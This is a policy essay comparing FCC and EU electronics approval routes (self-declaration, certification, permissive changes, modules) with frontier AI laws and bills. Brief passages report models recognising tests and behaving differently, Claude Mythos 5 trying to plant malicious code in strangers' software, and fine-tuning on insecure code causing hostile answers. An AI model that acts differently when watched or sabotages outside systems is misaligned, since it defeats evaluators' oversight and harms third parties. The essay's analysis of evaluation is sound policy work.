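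Paired tests have a closer counterpart in EMC, where an engineer can measure a clock with its frequency spreading on and off, or through a narrow filter and a wide one. The difference shows how much of the low reading comes from the technique. An evaluator can run the same task with and without signs of a test. Under the worst-case rule from EMC, the evaluator would report the worse result, which for Fable 5.2 in peralice's task is 34% instead of 7%. Even 34% may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some runs without the added sentence.

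Anthropic tries to reduce the effect of test awareness on Claude's behaviour. In its written guidance, it accepts that Claude may notice a test but asks it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". If the training worked, a model's results would still be informative even if it suspected a test in 96% of cases. Paired tests could provide some evidence of whether the training worked, although a capable model might recognise the pair.

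Evidence from real use is like retesting goods bought from shops, and is probably the strongest check on all the other evidence. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during internal use as well as in tests, so it can find some problems before outsiders get access. But this evidence comes only after the model has had a chance to cause harm, and the monitors that collect it often depend on the reasoning text that the AI Security Institute found less reliable.

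Evaluators can still learn from a test that the model has recognised. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 reasoned that real people were simulated, so an evaluator who had excused the same behaviour in an earlier simulation would have missed the warning.

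## The FCC's two approval routes and American AI law

Regulators can more safely leave testing to the maker when the tests are easy to repeat and hard to game. The FCC roughly follows this reasoning for electronics. A company can sell a computer monitor on its own declaration of conformity, but a Wi-Fi router needs a certificate from a private body. For technologies without mature test methods, that body must also consult the FCC's staff before granting the certificate. American AI laws and bills are starting to make a similar distinction, although the tests they rely on are much less reliable.

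### A monitor with a declaration

The monitor's route is called the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. The company that makes or imports the monitor tests it or pays a laboratory to do so. The laboratory needs no accreditation, and no outsider has to review the result. If the measurements are within the limits, the company declares that the monitor complies in a written statement supplied with it, often in the manual.

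The FCC (2017) requires this statement to name a responsible party with a presence in the United States, so that the agency can link the product to someone accountable for it. The responsible party is liable if the monitor breaks the rules. It keeps the test results and records of the design and the factory's production checks, and must give the FCC evidence of compliance on request. Buyers get the statement but not the test report, and the FCC may never see the report either.

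### A router with a certificate

The maker of a Wi-Fi router has to use an accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises. An accreditation body reassesses the laboratory at least every two years. The laboratory measures the router's transmissions and writes a report. The maker submits the report to a private telecommunication certification body (TCB), with a signed statement that everything in the application is true.

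The TCB reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant the certificate, a decision it may not outsource. It also checks that the router is not on the FCC's list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The TCB then sends the FCC the test data and anything else it relied on. When the TCB grants the certificate, the FCC publishes everything that is not confidential on its website, so anyone can look up the router's test results, but not the monitor's.

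The maker keeps the same basic records as it would for a monitor, and the certificate doesn't relieve it of liability for false statements. The TCB also has continuing duties, including retesting a sample of the products it has certified. According to the FCC's 2026 order (FCC 26-28), 23 of the 39 recognised TCBs are in the United States and the rest are in seven other countries. The FCC can withdraw recognition from any of them for "just cause".

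### How the FCC sorts products

The router gets more scrutiny largely because it is more likely to cause interference and the effects could be more serious. A monitor radiates only by accident, and the American limit of 150 microvolts per metre at 3 m corresponds to about 7 billionths of a watt if it radiates equally in all directions in open space. A router transmits on purpose, and at 2.4 GHz the rules allow its transmitter up to 1 watt, roughly 150 million times as much. Some Wi-Fi channels near 5.6 GHz also overlap with the weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds, so a badly designed router could disrupt a safety system as well as television reception.

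The FCC's own staff used to process applications for certificates. In 1998 the agency created private TCBs to take on this work, expecting to spend less on applications and to "redirect resources toward enforcement of the rules". Its 2026 order recalled this aim and agreed with commenters who wanted stronger enforcement, which suggests that handing over the reviews was easier than following up with enforcement.

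Until 2017, self-approval had two forms. Under verification, a company did whatever testing or analysis was needed to make sure its product complied. The Declaration of Conformity, which covered home computers and accessories such as monitors, also required testing by an accredited laboratory, a written statement and an FCC logo on the product. The FCC concluded that testing technology, equipment and standards had improved enough to make accreditation unnecessary. Without that requirement the two procedures were nearly the same, so in 2017 the FCC merged them into the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, which still requires the written statement but makes the logo optional.

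A few commenters argued against relaxing the testing requirements. The FCC replied that the change would not appreciably raise the risk of harmful interference. That reply was more a judgement about monitors and similar products than proof that the tests had no problems. Five years earlier, Lee and colleagues had found large differences between laboratories' results. But a wrong result for a monitor rarely does much damage, so the FCC could tolerate some bad measurements.

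The FCC can also move a type of device from self-declaration to certification if that type proves more likely to cause interference because it is hard to design, manufacture or test. A company can choose certification for any device, and can return to self-declaration later if certification isn't worth the cost.

### Consulting the FCC when test methods are immature

An accredited laboratory is less useful when nobody has agreed how to test a technology, so the FCC publishes a list of equipment and types of testing that need pre-approval guidance. When a TCB receives an application covered by the list, it does an initial review and decides which questions to ask the FCC. It uses the answers to complete its review, supplies a sample of the product if FCC staff want one, and submits the whole file with a request to grant the certificate. The staff may ask for more information or further tests.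 The TCB issues the certificate only after FCC engineers have examined the case.

The FCC's laboratory division processed 1,202 of these items in 2025, or about 100 a month, and the wait can last several months. If the average wait were three months, about 300 items would be waiting at any time. The 2026 order requires the staff to publish data on waiting times. It also creates a faster queue, with a shorter list, for products tested in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements. The FCC's reasons for the faster queue mainly concern national security, because a laboratory's location does not make an immature test method more reliable.

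### State laws and the developer's own framework

The state AI laws already in force or about to take effect are closest to the monitor's route. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and neither requires government approval before a model's release. When the two laws were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the frameworks would have to explain, among other things, the developer's security measures and its policies for assessing and reducing risk.

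Federal drafts have included similar requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the framework rules in one of them, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the state laws. Under that draft, a large developer's framework would set out its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it governs itself and how it decides to use a model internally. The developer would review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on this approach, even though governments have become less interested in AI safety in other respects.

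The monitor's maker declares that its product meets a limit set by the FCC, whereas an AI developer largely writes its own requirement. The developer can choose the threshold, the tests and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. A monitor maker with the same freedom could set the emission limit just above what its product emitted.

The AI developer does have to be more open. Outsiders can read its framework and compare it with what the company does, while a monitor's test report usually stays in the manufacturer's files. This openness helps only if the framework is specific enough for someone to notice a breach, and if a breach has consequences. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the developers covered have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Damage to a company's reputation may well matter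 more.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Like certification, they use an outside assessor, but they take place once a year, whereas a TCB examines each new router before it goes on sale. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November, so a yearly audit could easily come after several important releases.

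Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts in December may have to wait a month for the standards. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for completing the audits. Like these companies, a router maker chooses and pays its assessors, but those assessors need accreditation and recognition from the FCC. AI auditors have no established equivalent of either.

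### Federal bills and approval before release

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

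Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before an advanced model is released, with independent organisations doing the verification. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The table compares the state laws and federal proposals with the FCC's routes.

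| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | Government's role in release | Nearest FCC parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | In force; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developer, against its own framework | No approval needed | Self-declaration, but without a common limit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed; audits from 2028 | Independent auditor, once a year | No approval through the audit | Outside assessment, but on a yearly schedule |
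| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | Can block a dangerous model | Private assessors without fixed technical limits |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Must approve release | Certification with pre-approval guidance |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Sets standards and can block release | FCC staff's own reviews before TCBs |

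An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also make government testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's testing programme, which would sit in the Department of Energy and cover developers whose systems exceed a computing power threshold.

The July version of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan later revised, defined acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Under that definition, someone would need to weigh benefits and risks for each model, and two honest assessors could easily disagree. A CISPR committee makes a somewhat similar trade-off when it sets an emission limit, but it does so once for a whole class of products, and the laboratory then only has to measure each product's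 emissions.

### Government review without a published procedure

The federal government has already delayed a model's release without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress describes the events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it was not intended to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

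The think tank criticises the administration, but Hashim and colleagues also describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the government's current approach. OpenAI's participation was formally voluntary, but the company had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose public access to its models.

In some ways this episode resembles pre-approval guidance. A developer had a new product, the usual tests did not settle whether it was safe to release, and government staff looked at it first. The 12-day wait was much shorter than the FCC's queue. But an applicant to the FCC can read the list and the rules in advance, and the public can see the file afterwards. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the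 framework. Other developers could learn little from the GPT-5.6 case about what the government would want from them.

### Frontier models and the guidance list

A frontier model is a poor candidate for the monitor's route under the FCC's criteria, because the possible harm is much more serious and nobody can estimate its likelihood well. Ordinary certification also fits poorly, because it depends on accredited laboratories using an agreed method. Agent testing is far from that point. In Seah and colleagues' joint exercise, some tasks were broken and graders disagreed. Pre-approval guidance suits frontier models better because it lets assessment go ahead while the methods are still immature, and brings in government experts for the doubtful parts.

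An AI regulator could publish a similar list of evaluations that require consultation. It might include tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and tests of agents that will have access to outside systems. An evaluator who ran a listed test would send the method and findings to government staff before a developer relied on them for a release. Developers of less capable models could keep declaring conformity themselves. This would concentrate scarce attention on the hardest cases, as the FCC's sorting does.

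Products on the FCC's list still have to meet technical rules, so the staff mainly need to decide how to show that a device complies. The analogy is weaker for a frontier model because officials would often also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. That would give them far more discretion and make their decisions harder for a developer to predict or challenge.

Models that belong on the list are also harder to identify in advance. A TCB can see from an application that a device uses a listed technology, but a model's dangerous abilities may appear only during testing. Lawmakers use measures that are easier to check, such as the developer's revenue in the state laws or computing power in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. These could miss a dangerous model that a small company trained cheaply.

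Finally, items may never leave an AI list. The FCC dropped the accredited-laboratory requirement for monitors once it considered the test methods mature. Evaluations of frontier models can become too easy within a year, and newer models are better at recognising when they are being evaluated. Some categories might therefore need government review indefinitely, and the staff's workload would grow as developers released more models.

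### Delay and scarce expertise

A wait of several months would hurt an AI developer more than it hurts most router makers. Mythos 5.2 came only about seven months after Mythos was announced, so a model could spend much of its time as the company's best model waiting for approval. Developers would press for exemptions, and might do more of their work with unreleased models. A review that covered only public release would miss risks from internal use, which is a point in favour of the SAFE AI Act's broader testing.

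Legislation is slow too. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. These orders would help if officials already knew a model was dangerous, but during those 18 months they would have to find that out without most of the new testing regime.

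More staff would shorten the queue, if the government could find them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the federal centre that assesses new AI models as tiny and without a permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. The centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

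The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for approval before release and concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allows. An understaffed centre would either delay every model or approve models it had barely examined. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about that bill. The post lists the new office's duties, which include licensing verification organisations, writing rules for their reports, deciding what counts as a substantial modification to a model, and reviewing incident reports.

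In 1998, the FCC turned to private assessors to relieve its workload because it had a large volume of fairly similar applications to hand over. The case for doing the same with frontier AI seems weaker because there are few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry from scratch.

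The small number of customers could also make private assessors less independent. A TCB that refuses to certify a router can usually find other work. If five developers were divided among three AI assessors, each assessor would have fewer than two clients on average, and refusing to approve one client's model could threaten the firm. Accreditation would not remove that pressure, but it might help to pay for assessments through a levy on all developers and have a regulator assign the assessors. The assessors would still need enough work between major releases to keep their experts.

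Government assessors can also come under pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the federal centre to report informally to one of its offices. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political reasons. It wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure and court review. These safeguards would be more important for AI than for routers, because there are so few AI developers that favouring one could affect a large part of the market.

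### Who has to prove what

Under certification, the router maker must show that its product complies before selling it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have shifted much of that burden to the government for AI. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

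The dispute is difficult because the evidence is often too weak to prove either side's case. A developer may be unable to show that its model would not help a novice build a weapon, and the government may be unable to show that it would, so whoever bears the burden of proof will tend to lose. A router's maker can usually meet that burden with a measurement, so the burden is fairly light. If an AI law put the burden on developers without saying how much evidence was enough, officials could block almost any capable model. Anthropic's reported standard has the opposite problem, because a court could find a serious risk plausible and still be unable to act on it.

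Liability could reduce the number of questions that must be settled before release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part to define in the proposal it reviewed, because the proposal gives only a principle and leaves the workable standard for later. Liability is also less useful against the worst harms, since no company can pay full compensation for a catastrophe.

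Developers also object that outside review exposes their secrets. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a director of the industry group NetChoice warns that compulsory audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. AI safety groups reply that going without the audits would be riskier. The FCC handles a similar conflict by withholding the confidential parts of an application and publishing the rest. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need to withhold more, because the questions in a biology evaluation might help an attacker.

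## Modified products and built-in modules

An FCC certificate covers a product as the laboratory tested it, but manufacturers keep changing products after approval, for example because a supplier stops making a chip or customers want a different antenna. If every change needed a new certificate, manufacturers would delay harmless improvements, but if none did, certificates would soon no longer match the products being sold. The FCC therefore sorts changes mainly by their effect on the product's radio emissions. AI models change more often than routers do, and customers make many of the changes.

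### Three classes of change to a certified radio

eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* sets out three classes of "permissive change", which let a product keep its certificate and identification number. A Class I change makes none of the characteristics reported to the FCC any worse, and the maker files nothing. Swapping a router's antenna for a similar one of equal gain normally needs no filing. (Gain is how strongly an antenna concentrates energy in one direction.) An antenna with lower gain sounds even safer, but some routers must detect radar and move off its channel, and a low-gain antenna picks up radar less well. The FCC's *Permissive Change Policies* (2008), an older version of its guidance, therefore requires a filing for that swap.

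A Class II change worsens the reported performance but keeps it within the rules. The certificate holder files new test results for whatever the change affects, and cannot sell the modified product until it receives an acknowledgement. The 2008 guidance also puts some chip replacements in this class. In *Information for Class II Permissive change*, the maker of the E2900 radio explains that the radio's frequency-control chip had become obsolete. The replacement worked differently inside, so the maker had to show that it did the same job, matched the old chip pin for pin and left the radio's parameters unchanged.

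Under the guidance, stray emissions can rise by up to 3 dB without being considered worse, provided they stay within the limit. A 3 dB rise is a doubling of power, but competent laboratories can differ by about that much when they measure the same source. If the allowance were much smaller, measurement error would probably often be mistaken for a real increase.

Class III is for software-defined radios, in which software sets the frequency, the maximum power or the way the signal carries information. It covers changes such as new software that lets a radio transmit in an extra band. Before the FCC (2001) created this class, the maker would have needed a new certificate and might have had to recall radios just to relabel them. Now the maker tests the radio with the new software loaded, files the results, and waits for an acknowledgement before installing the software. The FCC chose not to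 ask for the code routinely, because reviewing it would be slow and would not necessarily show whether the radio complied.

Only the certificate holder can make a Class III change, so it is clear who is responsible. Another company can write new software, but it needs the holder's cooperation or its own certificate. The maker must prevent unauthorised software from changing the radio's approved settings. A radio that has had a Class II change cannot have a Class III change, partly because changes made at different times might combine in unknown ways.

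Some changes, such as adding an internal amplifier, need a new certificate, but anyone may change software that doesn't affect radio emissions.

Strict limits on changes can keep approved products from being fixed. In late 2025 the FCC barred permissive changes to equipment on its national security list, then added foreign-made drones and consumer routers to the list. The ban would have blocked security updates for models the agency had already approved, so the FCC had to waive it for those updates. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver until at least January 2029. In July the FCC granted a similar waiver for foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots.

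### A certified Wi-Fi module in a laptop

Laptop makers usually buy a Wi-Fi transmitter as a finished module with its own certificate. eCFR's *Modular transmitters* requires such a module to have its own shielding and power regulation, and a buffer on its data inputs so that it stays within the rules even if the laptop sends data too fast. The module must also pass its tests outside any other product. These conditions make its emissions depend as little as possible on the laptop, so the module's test results can carry over when it is installed.

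The laptop maker does not have to retest every channel and setting that the module's maker has fully tested. If the module's certificate is based on power measured at the antenna connector, the laptop maker should be able to reuse that measurement too. In return, the laptop maker must follow the module's instructions, use a permitted antenna and label the laptop as containing the module.

Many modules are approved only for use at least 20 cm from people, and a laptop's antenna may be closer than that. Someone must then reassess the user's exposure to radio energy. *KDB 996369*, a presentation by an FCC official (Szeliga, 2023), states that only the module's certificate holder can add new exposure tests to the module's file.

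The FCC's *Modular Transmitter Integration Guide* (2019) recommends spot checks on a finished laptop with all its transmitters running at once. Signals from two modules can mix and produce emissions that neither module produced alone, and the laptop's case or circuits can change what the antenna sends out. For a laptop with 5.8 GHz Wi-Fi, the search for unwanted emissions extends to 40 GHz. The modules' certificates do not cover noise from the processor and other digital circuits, so the laptop maker must deal with that separately.

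The laptop maker is responsible for the finished product and must not sell it in the United States if the combination exceeds the limits. The module's maker also keeps some responsibility, especially for a "limited" module, which lacks one of the usual protections and depends on the laptop to make up for it. *996369 D03 Module Integration Instructions & TCB Review* (Hermes, 2023), another FCC presentation, lists readability as the most common problem with the instructions that module makers supply, and the split in responsibility doesn't work if the laptop maker can't understand them.

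A banned module can disqualify a laptop, even though containing a certified module is not enough to certify it. According to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the FCC has since October 2025 treated a product as banned if it contains a module from a company named on the agency's security list.

### A model inside another company's product

A company that builds a recruitment tool or a coding assistant on someone else's model is in a similar position to the laptop maker. It would like to rely on the developer's evaluations and test only what it has added. But a model has nothing like the module's shielding. The company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any file the model opens all reach it as text, and any of them can change what it does. The developer's results are still useful evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of how the finished product will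 behave.

AI systems can also interfere with each other, as two transmitters can. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first supplier retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients but also changes the distribution of scores. The other two suppliers tested against the old distribution, so the ward alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. Spot checks on the whole chain could catch this, while a check on the updated system alone would show an improvement.

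One rule for radio modules would transfer fairly directly to AI models. When a module comes in two parts, it must not transmit unless it has verified that the FCC approved those parts together. A developer that hosts its own model could similarly make the model run only with the safety filters that evaluators tested with it.

### How much five common changes matter

This section covers five changes: a new version of the model, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), extra tools, a larger inference budget (how much text the model may process on a task) and fine-tuning by a customer (further training on the customer's own examples). The evidence on them is uneven, and much of it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

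A new version of a model can behave very differently, including in how it responds to a prompt, even when the version number barely changes. In peralice's small experiment, only the newer of two Claude Fable versions reacted strongly to the added sentence about a benchmark. A developer that had tested the sentence on the older model would reasonably have concluded that it made little difference.

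Tools affect which systems a model can reach as well as how well it performs. Removing Python barely lowered success rates in the 2025 joint exercise. Giving a model access to outside systems is the more serious change, because without that access Claude Mythos 5 could not have tried to plant malicious code in strangers' software.

Larger budgets barely helped the models in that exercise but did help in the UK institute's later work, so a result from one model may not hold for the next.

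Fine-tuning can have the least predictable effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples included a statement that the insecure code was for a security class. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may react differently, but the result shows how hard it can be to predict the effect of fine-tuning from the training data.

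### Where EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and for general-purpose models. For a high-risk system, the main question is whether someone has made a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change takes on the duties of the provider, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for putting a system on the market. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

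Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes that could affect who gets an interview are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

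Whether a modified AI system needs a new assessment depends partly on which changes the vendor planned for in the first one, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly. A radio maker can also get several antennas approved at the outset, but it has to show that the radio complies with them. The AI rule would be stronger if vendors had to test the changes they listed.

These rules are not yet settled. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to delay the high-risk requirements until late 2027 or 2028, and in June the Commission was still drafting its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr also doubts that the current wording suits AI agents. An agent with access to a company's files might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, even though no one deployed it for that purpose.

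According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's documentation duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission has said its approach may change as the technology does. Further training by the original developer does not legally create a new model, although developers of the most capable models must keep assessing the risks.

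The one-third threshold is easy to check, but very few customers will come near it. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion to exceed the threshold. Six thousand examples of 500 tokens each, about as many examples as in the set that altered GPT-4o, total 3 million tokens, or about a millionth of the amount needed. Unlike the FCC's approach, which looks at how a change affects emissions, this threshold measures only how much compute the change took.

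### A draft rule for AI models

An AI regulator could try to focus on the effects of a change, as the FCC does. The first assessment of a model would record the range of conditions tested, including the tools, the largest budget and the kinds of system prompt. The developer would only have to log a change within that range, but for a change outside it, the developer would have to file new results for every evaluation the change might affect. The model would need a new assessment if it crossed a capability threshold, or if the developer did another large training run, removed a safeguard or let the model act on outside systems for the first time.

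| Change | Treatment under the draft rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Filing; new assessment after a large training run or a crossed threshold | Behaviour may change in areas that nobody retested |
| New system prompt | Log entry if similar to tested prompts | Similar wording can have very different effects |
| Added tools | Filing; new assessment for first access to outside systems | Harmless tools may be risky in combination |
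| Larger inference budget | Log entry up to the tested maximum; filing above it | Users can divide a task among many runs |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Filing with tests of the fine-tuned model | Narrow training can have broad effects |

The rule works best for the budget, which is a single number with a tested maximum, like antenna gain. System prompts are the hardest case because customers write far too many to file, and peralice's result makes it hard to trust a judgement that two prompts are "similar". A developer could set conditions on prompts in its customer instructions, as a module maker does for antennas, and require each customer to spot-check the finished product.

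New model versions raise the same problem the FCC faced with security updates. If a developer finds that its model is helping people do something dangerous, users are worse off while the fix waits for an acknowledgement. The rule should let the developer release an urgent fix immediately and file the results later. Developers would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, so the exception should probably cover only changes that add restrictions and don't change the model's abilities.

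### No quick check that a change is harmless

The FCC can leave Class I changes to the maker because an engineer can measure the old and new versions and quickly see whether an emission has risen. A rise of 3 dB shows clearly on a receiver. By contrast, if a model misbehaved in 1% of runs and an update doubled this to 2%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

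Rarer failures are even harder to detect. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail up to about 10,000 times daily.

More runs would help with both calculations, and they take little compute if the tasks are short, but they would not reveal a behaviour that the test leaves out. An engineer can scan the whole radio spectrum that the rules cover, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could change. Someone who checked the fine-tuned GPT-4o only on programming tasks would have found insecure code but missed the hostile answers to ordinary questions. The evaluator also has to consider whether a newer version misbehaves less or has only become better at recognising the test.

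A log entry should therefore mean only that the developer looked for certain problems and did not find them. Reserving this treatment for changes that are easy to reverse, and monitoring the model after each one, would be safer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can undo a bad system prompt in minutes.

### Changes to released weights

Every part of the draft rule depends on someone controlling the model and being able to file. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and the developer may never find out. The FCC's requirement to keep unauthorised software out of a radio has no dependable equivalent for these models, because anyone who holds the weights can also change or remove the software around them.

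American radio law allows some modification by users. Licensed radio amateurs may alter certified equipment for use at amateur stations, and the station's licensee must make sure it still meets the technical standards. This works because the regulator knows who the licensee is and can revoke the licence. People who download a model may be anonymous, and in the EU nearly all of them would stay below the one-third threshold, so they would not become providers of the modified model.

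The original developer can act only before release. It could fine-tune the model in the ways a determined user might, give it powerful tools and a large budget, and decide whether to publish the weights based on the worst result. Laboratories similarly test a radio with the highest-gain antenna its maker will allow. The radio's maker can set that maximum, but the developer has to guess what users will be able to do with the weights a year later, with better tools and training methods than were available for the test.

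## The EU's EMC Directive and the AI Act

The FCC publishes its emission limits in its regulations. The EU's EMC Directive instead describes the result a product must achieve and leaves limits and test methods to voluntary standards. The EU used a similar design for its AI Act in 2024, before the standards it would depend on existed.

### Two short requirements and their standards

Annex I of the directive contains two general requirements, one on emissions and one on immunity. The immunity requirement is that equipment must tolerate the disturbance expected in normal use without an unacceptable loss of performance. A manufacturer can't directly measure whether a loss is "unacceptable", so it needs a more specific criterion to test against.

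Harmonised standards fill this gap. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that supports a particular law. According to Bisconti and Galisai, a technical committee drafts the text, and an annex maps its clauses to the legal provisions they support. Consultants appointed by the Commission check this mapping, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. In EMC, the committees often start from a CISPR text, so many European limits come from CISPR's calculations and compromises.

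Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/30/EU* (2014), the current EMC Directive, equipment that meets a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is presumed to meet the essential requirements that the standard covers. A machine that passes an emission standard, for example, gets no presumption about immunity. An authority can still test the equipment and show that it causes interference, but the burden of proof is on the authority. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standards has to prove for itself that its equipment meets the requirements.

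The manufacturer chooses between two procedures, built from "modules" that recur across EU product law. Under Module A, it assesses the product and declares conformity itself. The other procedure is Module B followed by Module C. In Module B, a notified body, which a member state has designated for this work, examines the design. For EMC, the notified body reviews the documents and does not have to examine a sample. The manufacturer can also limit this review to some aspects of the requirements and use Module A for the rest. In Module C, the manufacturer ensures that production matches the approved design.

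### A washing machine under Module A

A washing machine without Wi-Fi has a motor drive that gives off radio noise and a control board that has to keep working when another appliance disturbs the mains. Annex II of the EU's EMC Directive sets out what the maker has to do.

The maker first assesses the machine under all normal operating conditions, which would include heating, washing and spinning. If customers can set the machine up in several ways, the assessment must cover the configurations that represent its intended use. The usual standards are EN IEC 55014-1 for emissions from household appliances and EN IEC 55014-2 for their immunity. Other standards cover effects on the mains supply. The maker can run the tests itself or pay a laboratory to do so.

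The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with drawings, a list of the standards it applied, calculations, test reports and a risk analysis. It must control production so that later machines match the file. It puts the CE mark on each machine and signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. It keeps the declaration and the file for ten years after the machine goes on the market, but no outsider has to read them unless an authority asks for them.

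Now suppose the maker measures emissions in a factory hall that does not meet the standard's requirements for a test site. It loses the presumption of conformity for emissions but keeps it for immunity, where it followed the standard. The file must describe the maker's own solution, and to be convincing it would have to show how reflections in the hall affect the readings and why the machine still would not interfere with nearby radios. This could easily cost more than renting a proper chamber for a day, which is one reason most makers would follow a voluntary standard. The maker can still use Module A without anyone's approval, but it needs better arguments.

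### When the EU required an outside body

The washing machine's maker would have had less freedom under the original EMC Directive of 1989. Article 10 let a manufacturer declare conformity on its own only if it had applied the harmonised standards in full. If it had not, or if no standard existed, it had to compile a technical construction file that included a report or certificate from a "competent body". Radio transmitters needed a type-examination certificate from a notified body whether or not they met a standard. Outside review was therefore the exception for most other products, but the factory hall would have made it necessary.

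Transmitters moved to a separate law in 2000. Directive 2004/108/EC replaced the 1989 law in July 2007 and ended the compulsory report for all other equipment. Manufacturers could assess EMC themselves and consult a notified body if they wished. The 2014 directive kept this arrangement.

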